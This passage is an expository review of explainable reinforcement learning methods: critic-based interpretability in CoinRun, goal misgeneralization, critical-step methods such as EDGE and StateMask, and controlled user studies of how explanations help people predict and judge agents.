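The method also worked much worse on agents with less varied training. When an agent had trained on only 100 levels, two researchers judged about 20% of its features interpretable on average, compared with 84% after 100,000 levels. The agent trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorized how long each level took, and its value estimate relied on irrelevant background objects. Hilton and colleagues call the ratings subjective and consider the link between varied training and interpretability unproven.

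### An actor and a critic with different goals

In ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Hilton and colleagues note that this makes it hard to assign credit between the coin and the wall. If reaching the end should raise the estimate by 2 points, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Its estimates would be about the same in either case.

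In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a PPO agent on ordinary levels, where the coin is by the wall at the end, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicates this result and also finds that agents trained with coins spread across the rightmost fifth of a level learned to collect coins anywhere in it.

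Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no noticeable difference. The critic therefore responded to something about the end of the level, possibly the wall.

Langosco and colleagues then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall and fell after the agent passed it. An actor pursuing the same goal as the critic would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. They conclude that the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, although the designers had rewarded neither.

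Both parts of the network were in an unfamiliar situation, so this experiment doesn't show that they disagreed during training. In the training levels, both goals lead to the same run, so an engineer could not have found the difference there. Conditional averaging would have the same problem because it would give the coin and the wall equal credit for both behavior and the value estimate, as it did with the arrow and the distance on the road sign.

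The critic is therefore an unreliable guide to an agent's goal. Using it to predict where the agent would stop would have given the wrong answer all 114 times. It also predicted reward poorly, because its estimate was high at the end of levels where the agent had already missed the coin.

### Finding the moments that decided the reward

The methods so far give credit to parts of the screen, while EDGE and StateMask give it to moments in an episode. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues) finds these moments by training a separate model on the states, actions and rewards from recorded episodes, so it doesn't need the agent's own network.

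EDGE first converts each time step into a list of numbers that also reflects what happened before it. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of how strongly data points are related, then uses similarities between time steps and between whole episodes to give each step a single number $f_t$. Finally, the model predicts the reward y as a weighted sum:

$$y = \sum_t w_t f_t + \varepsilon$$

The term ε is random noise, and the size of the weight $w_t$ indicates how important step t is. In the basic version, these weights are the same for every episode. To explain a particular episode, the researchers also mark the steps that are closely correlated with the most important ones.

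This method finds moments that predict the reward, but those moments may not have determined it. A low battery reading in the parcel robot's second minute might predict a late delivery even if nothing the robot could have done in that minute would have helped.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, change the agent's actions instead. They train a mask, the second network that decides when the agent moves at random, to minimize

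$$\bigl|\eta(\text{masked agent}) - \eta(\text{original agent})\bigr|$$

where η is the expected return. A further term encourages the mask to use random moves, because otherwise it could reach zero by never interfering. In Pong, the important steps turn out to be those when the ball is approaching the agent's paddle. Once the agent has hit the ball away, it can move at random for a while without losing anything.

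The absolute value is there because replacing a bad move with a random one can improve the return. A mask that maximized the return would replace a weak agent's worst mistakes and so label them unimportant. When Cheng and colleagues tried that version on poorly trained agents, its explanations were less accurate.

Across ten games, the masked agents' average return differed from the original agents' by 0% to 15%, with a mean of 5.2%. The mask therefore did little damage to performance, but so would a mask that rarely intervened. In five of the ten games, the researchers set the weight of the term that encourages random moves to zero.

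### Testing the moments

A separate fidelity test, which Guo and colleagues designed, is more informative. It takes the steps that a method ranks in the top 10%, for example, and finds the longest unbroken run among them. The researchers replay the episode up to the start of that run, make the agent act at random until the run ends, and then let it finish normally. In the version that Cheng and colleagues use, the score is

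$$\log\frac{|d|}{d_{\max}} - \log\frac{l}{L}$$

where d is the change in reward, $d_{\max}$ is the largest possible change, l is the length of the run and L is the length of the episode. Suppose that 10 random moves in a 100-step episode change the reward by half the maximum. The score is log(0.5) − log(0.1) = 1.61, using natural logarithms. If it took 20 random moves to do the same damage, the score would be 0.92.

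Cheng and colleagues ran this test on 500 episodes per game. StateMask scored higher than EDGE and two methods based on value estimates in all ten games. The test somewhat favors StateMask, because both the test and StateMask's training replace actions with random ones.

They also attacked each agent at the 10% of time steps that each method ranked highest. The table shows the change in each agent's winning rate in percentage points. One of the value-based methods picks the states with the highest estimated value, and the other picks those with the largest gap between the best action's value and the average over all actions.

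| Game | StateMask | EDGE | Highest value | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −84.9 | −63.0 | −0.4 | −36.2 |
| You Shall Not Pass (robots blocking each other) | −35.9 | −2.6 | −14.8 | −28.9 |
| Connect Four | −35.4 | −33.3 | −26.3 | −22.6 |
| DouDizhu (a card game) | −29.9 | −0.3 | −18.6 | −25.2 |
| StarCraft II | −83.0 | −70.0 | −77.3 | −72.0 |

The Pong result is the clearest evidence here that a value estimate can be a poor guide to performance. Attacking the agent in its highest-valued states barely reduced its performance, probably because the value is highest when the agent has practically won the point and its actions no longer matter. The gap between action values did better than the value itself in three of the five games, as one would expect if an action matters only when the alternatives are worse. It did slightly worse in Connect Four and StarCraft II, although the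 StarCraft II results varied too much between runs to rank the four methods reliably.

Cheng and colleagues suggest another reason for the weakness of value-based methods. A value network tends to give similar estimates for many states in a row, so it is hard to pick out one decisive moment.

The researchers also retrained agents from the start of the critical sequences that StateMask had found, which raised winning rates by only 0.5 to 2.4 points in the four of these games where they tried it. A later method, *RICE* (2024), identifies critical steps about as accurately as StateMask with much less training, and gets larger improvements from retraining.

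None of these methods explains what made a moment decisive. StateMask can show that the parcel robot's trip depended on what it did at the junction, but not whether the battery reading or the door was responsible. It can also miss two important moments whose effects on the reward cancel out.

### What an intervention adds to a map

A saliency map compares two outputs of a network at one instant, whereas the game continues after an intervention, so researchers can count collisions, deaths or lost games. The experiments are therefore closer to the performance explanations of Beechey and colleagues, which also follow the consequences of missing information.

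The buzzsaw edit provides one of the numbers such an explanation would need. If the coin is worth 1 and we ignore the discount, the original agent's expected return is about 0.993 and the edited agent's is about 0.870. The difference of 0.12 estimates what the buzzsaw feature adds when the agent has all its other information. A Shapley value would average this with what the feature adds to every smaller set of features, so the edit alone is not enough to calculate one.

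Making the buzzsaws invisible gives a larger difference, about 0.32, but it doesn't measure the effect of not knowing whether a buzzsaw is there. The network receives a picture of a clear path, which is evidence that there is no buzzsaw. An agent that didn't know might jump more cautiously. Removing a chess piece causes the same problem, because the program receives a board without the piece rather than one where the piece's position is unknown. In their calculations, Beechey and colleagues avoid this by averaging over the states that fit what the agent knows.

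In both the small games and the trained networks, value estimates and behavior can depend on different things. On an open road in Enduro, the advantage map was nearly blank but the value map was not. This resembles an agent that always goes north, which needs neither coordinate to choose its actions even though its value depends on one of them. The Pong attack results also fit the finding that a feature can affect the value estimate without affecting the return.

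The CoinRun results seem to suggest the opposite, because objects that Hilton and colleagues found through the value estimate also mattered for the agent's success. The same overlap can occur in the small games. In the last guess in Mastermind, the same features get credit for the guess, the return and the estimate. Similarly, a buzzsaw lowers the chance of finishing, requires a jump, and ends the run if the agent doesn't make one. Without the edit, however, an engineer could not have told a buzzsaw from a feature that affects only the estimate.

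## Controlled studies with people

An explanation can describe a network accurately without helping anyone understand the agent. To test whether it helps, researchers show an agent to several groups of people, give each group a different explanation or none, and set everyone the same task. The task is often about something other than what the explanation describes. For example, people might see an agent's value estimates and then have to predict its next action.

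### Describing an agent and predicting it

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment of this kind with 124 people at Oregon State University. The researchers excluded computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course, but 97 participants had played strategy games for at least ten hours. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) analyzes the same sessions at greater length.

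The agent controlled a tank with four objects around it and had to attack one of them each turn. It gained points when enemies took damage and lost points when it or its allies did. At each of 14 decisions, participants clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack, then saw what it did along with their group's explanation, if any. After the last decision, they described in writing how the agent worked.

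One group saw no explanation, one saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, and one saw both maps and bars. The bars split the agent's value estimate for each action into six types of reward, and the maps marked the objects that most affected those estimates. Both therefore explained value estimates, while the participants' tasks were about behavior.

Descriptions earned 25 points for each of four basic facts they included, such as that the agent attacks enemies rather than allies. People who saw both explanations scored higher than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). The published variances imply a gap of about 23 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7 to 38. Neither explanation alone produced a statistically significant gain over no explanation.

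People who saw reward bars, with or without maps, outscored everyone else by about 0.46 standard deviations (p = 0.012). The same comparison for maps showed a difference of about 0.31 standard deviations (p = 0.086), which is weaker evidence of a benefit.

The bars also revealed a fault that the agent's behavior did not show. Even when attacking an enemy, the agent predicted large penalties for harming its allies, because it had sometimes attacked allies at random during training. Only eight people noticed this, and all of them had seen the bars. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent tries to maximize its score, 36 had seen the bars. This result is less convincing because the researchers had introduced the bars as predictions of the agent's future score, which may have given participants the idea.

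The explanations did not consistently help people predict the agent's next action. Each of the four groups, including the one without explanations, was most accurate at several decisions. At three decisions, people with both explanations did worst and people with none did best. At one of these three, a participant without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some people with both explanations tried to take everything they had seen into account. At two other decisions, no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing.

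The bars did seem to help people predict one of the agent's habits, which was to ignore enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy to attack. Both groups with bars predicted this better than both groups without them at all three decisions where it mattered. None of the six types of reward was for damaging tanks, which may have made the habit easier to spot.

People who saw the bars also reported more mental demand on a standard questionnaire than people who saw only maps, by about half a standard deviation (p = 0.007). People with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups together. The group with both explanations also saw up to four times as many rows of maps as the maps-only group, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of adding bars.

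The p-values probably understate the uncertainty somewhat. The researchers randomly assigned explanations to 55 sessions of one to six people rather than to individuals, but their tests treated every participant as independent.

### Explaining an action by its consequences

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) found a clearer improvement in prediction in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*. They recruited 120 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and divided them evenly into four groups. Everyone watched an agent play a simplified version of StarCraft II with four actions.

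The explanations came from a causal graph. People specified which variables affected which, and the training program learned the strength of each effect. To explain an action, the system gave the action's immediate effect and the goal at the end of the causal chain, but not the steps between them. Participants could also ask why the agent had not done something else, such as build barracks. The answer in that case was that more supply depots would serve its goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings.

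One group saw this version, a second saw a more detailed one, a third saw a simpler one that named only a variable the action was likely to increase, and a fourth saw the video alone. After five explained clips, participants watched eight new ones and chose what the agent would do next. They got 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer, so someone who always answered "I don't know" would score 8.

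| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 | Gain over no explanation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.53 | |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 | 0.43 (−1.43 to 2.30) |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 | 1.67 (−0.20 to 3.53) |
| Causal | 10.90 | 2.40 (0.53 to 4.27) |

When the researchers gave no points for "I don't know", the scores corresponded to about 5.5 correct predictions out of 8 with the causal explanation and 4.2 with no explanation. The gain is useful, but its interval is wide. The experiment also doesn't show that the shorter causal explanation is better than the detailed one, since their scores differed by only 0.73 points, with an interval from −1.13 to 2.60.

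Part of the gain may come from learning the game. The graph contains human knowledge about how StarCraft works, and someone who learns that supply depots help an army grow could use that fact to predict what any sensible player would do. In four of the eight test clips, the agent's behavior also followed a causal chain that participants had already seen, and they did slightly worse on the other four.

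People's ratings of the explanations only partly matched how well they predicted the agent's behavior. They rated the causal explanation significantly higher than the relevant-variable one for being complete, sufficiently detailed and satisfying, and significantly higher than the video alone for sufficient detail. But the causal explanation did not significantly increase how well people said they understood the agent, even though it helped them predict what the agent would do. It also did not significantly increase their trust in the agent. Madumal and colleagues suggest the agent may not have been a trustworthy StarCraft player.

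### Using value estimates to choose what people see

A person deciding whether to buy a parcel robot could watch it for a week and see almost nothing but empty halls. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, present an algorithm that picks a few short clips instead. It scores each state by the difference between the agent's highest and lowest action values:

$$I(s) = \max_a q^\pi(s,a) - \min_a q^\pi(s,a)$$

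At the robot's usual junction, where turning left has a value of 7 and turning right has a value of 5, the score is 2. At the top of the stairs, where turning back might have a value of 6 and driving down a value of −50, the score is 56. A video made this way would show the stairs and leave out the junction.

In the experiments, the program ran 50 simulated games and kept the five highest-scoring moments, each with enough of the surrounding play to make a 40-step clip. It left a gap between clips so that they wouldn't overlap. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the video and keeps whichever has the higher score, so the video is less likely to repeat similar moments.

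The viewer sees only behavior, but the value estimates determine which behavior is shown. Reward shaping would not affect this choice if the values were exact, because it changes every action value in a state by the same amount. Errors in the values can affect it, as Amir and Amir acknowledge. If a badly trained robot has not learned that stairs are dangerous, they would get a low score, and the video might leave out the robot's behavior on stairs, which a buyer most needs to see.

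The formula also depends on the worst available action, even if the agent would never take it. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an example from a small version of Pac-Man, a maze game in which the player eats food and avoids ghosts. The formula picks out states where the food is right next to the player, since eating it is much better than moving away, but few people would need an explanation of that move.

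### Judging which agent is better

Amir and Amir tested the clips with agents that played Ms. Pac-Man. They trained the agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes, and their average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. Participants watched videos of two agents at a time, with the score hidden, and chose one to play for them. They earned a small bonus for choosing the better agent.

In the first experiment, 40 people compared agents using HIGHLIGHTS clips, random clips, and unedited footage from the start of play. The odds of a correct choice were 2.38 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips. If 60% of choices were correct with random clips, for example, about 78% would be correct with HIGHLIGHTS. The odds were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with footage from the start, which was especially misleading about the best agent because that agent took more risks early on.

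A second experiment with 48 people found odds ratios of 3.06 for HIGHLIGHTS and 5.15 for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, both compared with random clips. The more varied clips from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped most with the two weakest agents, whose average scores were closest.

These are good results for judging performance from behavior, but the agents' average scores would have shown which agent was better in every comparison. Clips are more useful when the score leaves out something the buyer cares about, such as scraped walls, but the experiments didn't test such a case.

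*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that such studies mostly tested whether people could see how proficient an agent was, not whether they understood its limitations. It argues that clips chosen by value differences tend to show an agent at its best. Some HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, however, did show the weakest agent getting caught. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, find that summarizing each agent separately limits how well people can compare two agents. Their method instead looks for situations where the agents disagree.

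### Identifying an agent's priorities

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) combined HIGHLIGHTS videos with saliency maps. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) report that the maps added little to people's understanding in that study. People found them hard to interpret, and a map that changes throughout a video is hard to follow.

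Septon and colleagues replaced the maps with reward bars and the videos with still images. They ran two experiments on Mechanical Turk, one with a car on a highway (127 people after exclusions) and one with Ms. Pac-Man (159 people). Each experiment had four groups, which saw either moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or randomly sampled ones, with or without reward bars. Participants saw several agents trained with different rewards and had to say which of two things each agent prioritized, such as driving fast or staying in the right-hand lane.

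The bars improved people's answers in both experiments. With randomly sampled moments, for example, the p-value was 0.014 on the highway and below 0.001 in Ms. Pac-Man. Without bars, choosing the moments with HIGHLIGHTS helped in Ms. Pac-Man (p = 0.002) but made no significant difference on the highway. When people had bars, it made no significant difference overall in either game.

The results for individual agents were less uniform. One highway agent got 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, so its priorities were fairly close:

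| What people saw | Success rate for this agent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 18% | 3% to 33% |
| HIGHLIGHTS moments | 26% | 10% to 42% |
| Random moments with bars | 44% | 34% to 54% |
| HIGHLIGHTS moments with bars | 55% | 41% to 69% |

The best group was right only about half the time. For a Ms. Pac-Man agent that slightly preferred ghosts to ordinary food, people did better with HIGHLIGHTS moments alone (30%) than with random moments plus bars (20%).

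The task suited the bars because people had to rank types of reward, which the bars displayed by name. For Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers had also determined the correct answers partly from the agents' action values, which the bars divide up. The experiment therefore shows that people can read an agent's priorities from its estimates, but gives less reason to think that they could predict what the agent would do or achieve.

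These bars are also a questionable basis for judging performance, because Septon and colleagues trained their agents with hybrid reward architecture, whose parts can be poor forecasts of reward. The agent that walked into a wall while predicting gold it never collected was trained with the same method.

### When confidence and accuracy part

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people recruited through the crowdsourcing site Prolific to identify an agent's goal. They trained Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with one of four goals: eat dots, eat energy pills and ghosts, survive, or lose a life as quickly as possible. Participants answered four questions with each of four types of explanation and rated their confidence in each answer.

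One of the four explanations was a video of what the agent had done in a similar situation during training. Another used words and a chart to describe the rewards the agent expected over its next 40 steps. The other two were a sentence about its next action and a SARFA saliency map, which marks the features that most affect the agent's choice of action. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Confident answers, out of 400 | Correct when confident | Rated understanding, out of 5 |
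|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 271 | 57% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 180 | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 220 | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 188 | 24% | 3.23 |

With 400 answers for each type, the sampling error is about 4 or 5 percentage points either way, and probably a little more because each person gave four of those answers. The result for expected rewards depends mostly on one goal. Only the agent that tried to lose a life expected negative rewards, and people identified its goal 50.5% of the time. They identified the other three goals about 30% of the time on average.

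The saliency maps sometimes led people to the same wrong answer. For every goal, the most common answer was incorrect, and many people thought the agent trying to lose a life was eating dots. SARFA's maps had matched chess players' judgments well, but only for single moves. A map that marks a ghost does not show whether the agent is trying to avoid it or run into it.

Videos worked best here, but reward bars beat videos in the experiments by Septon and colleagues. The likely reason is that their bars had names such as "eating normal pill", while the forecast of expected rewards gave only amounts and times. Someone who sees a reward of 1 coming in six steps still has to work out what the agent will get it for. The bars and the forecast both explain value estimates, so how an explanation labels rewards may matter as much as what it explains.

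People rated the next-action sentences almost as highly as the videos for understanding, even though their answers with the sentences were barely better than guessing. They were confident or very confident in more than half of those answers, and 28% of these confident answers were correct. Towers and colleagues conclude that such ratings can't establish whether an explanation works. They also say that the tested explanations caused people to overestimate their abilities. That claim is too strong because no group answered without an explanation, and people might have been just as overconfident without one.

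In the second HIGHLIGHTS experiment, people choosing between the best and worst agents were more confident with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV than with ordinary HIGHLIGHTS (odds ratio 2.82, p = 0.001), but not significantly more accurate. The best and worst agents were the easiest pair to tell apart, so there may have been little room for accuracy to improve.

Some recent work still relies partly on ratings. In a study for *CausalXRL*, participants rated its local causal models higher than its single overview graph on whether the explanation contained enough information (4.38 versus 3.75 on average). They also rated the local models highly for reliability. These ratings measure preference, and would be better evidence of understanding if participants had also predicted the agents' behavior more accurately.

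*ReShap* (2026) includes an objective task as well as questions about trust. In the task, 50 people look at Ms. Pac-Man states and a decision tree and work out which action the tree selects. This tests whether they can read the tree, but not whether they could predict the PPO agent used for comparison, which scores lower than the tree and so must sometimes act differently.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) directly compares new explanations of teams of agents with a baseline. Each participant answered prediction questions using both, in an order that the researchers varied. People did better with the new explanations, which distinguished what was certain to happen from what was only possible and showed how the agents' tasks depended on one another.

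### Which abilities the experiments tested

The table groups the main results by what the explanation covers and which ability was tested. HIGHLIGHTS is under behavior because viewers see the agent's behavior. The written descriptions that Anderson and colleagues collected are under priorities, though they fit there only approximately.

| Target explained | Predicting actions | Judging competence | Identifying priorities | Deciding when to rely on the agent |
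|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Madumal and colleagues: better with causal explanations | Amir and Amir: better with selected clips | Towers and colleagues: 53% with videos, 22.5% with saliency maps | Huang and colleagues: more trust in the better-trained agent |
| Performance | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Value estimate | Anderson and colleagues: no consistent gain | Empty | Septon and colleagues: better with reward bars; Anderson and colleagues: better descriptions with bars and maps | Empty |

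In a study by Huang and colleagues, described in the literature review by Anderson and colleagues, participants saw how two self-driving agents behaved in critical situations, such as heavy traffic, and put more trust in the agent with more training. Choosing which of two agents to trust is easier than deciding when to rely on one. A dispatcher with only one parcel robot, for example, has to decide which deliveries to give to a person instead, and none of these experiments tested that kind of decision.

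The performance row is empty because no participant in these experiments saw an explanation of why an agent's return was high or low. Amir and Amir tested whether people could judge an agent's performance from clips, but the clips didn't explain that performance. Beechey and Şimşek define such an explanation and can approximate it, but they check their approximations against exact calculations, which doesn't test whether people would understand the numbers.

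The value-estimate row contains the only direct tests of whether explaining an agent's value estimates helps people understand other things about the agent. Results were better when people had to identify the agent's priorities than when they had to predict its actions. This makes sense, because a person who knows an agent's priorities still has to work out which action serves them.

### What these experiments cannot show

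The sessions were short. Participants typically spent 14 minutes on the study by Towers and colleagues and about two hours on the one by Anderson and colleagues. A single session can't show whether someone who sees reward bars every day for a month would read them much faster or stop looking at them.

The games were also small. Anderson and colleagues' agent had only four actions, yet the full display had 24 reward bars with five saliency maps for each. The same display for a game with hundreds of actions would be unreadable, so a designer would have to choose what to leave out, and people's results would depend on that choice.

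Most of the larger studies recruited participants online, and some participants struggled with the task. Several people in Towers and colleagues' study said they found the survey or the explanations confusing, and the researchers regretted not including attention checks. Crowd workers rated the forecasts of expected rewards the hardest to use, but an engineer who understood value estimates might have done better with them.

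Targets are hard to compare mainly because the explanations also differed in format. Septon and colleagues compared bars on still images with videos that had no bars. Towers and colleagues compared a video, a picture and two kinds of text. If a video of behavior works better than a chart of value estimates, the cause could be either the target or the format.

A fairer experiment would present every explanation in the same form. Three groups could see charts of how much the parcel robot's coordinates, battery reading and door sensor contributed to the left turn, for the first group, the expected return, for the second, or the value estimate, for the third. A fourth group would see no chart. Everyone would then predict the robot's next turn, choose the better of two robots, and decide which deliveries to give to a person. The groups would need to be large. With 30 people in each, Madumal and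 colleagues could measure a difference only to within about 1.9 points out of 16, and halving that margin would take about 120 people per group.
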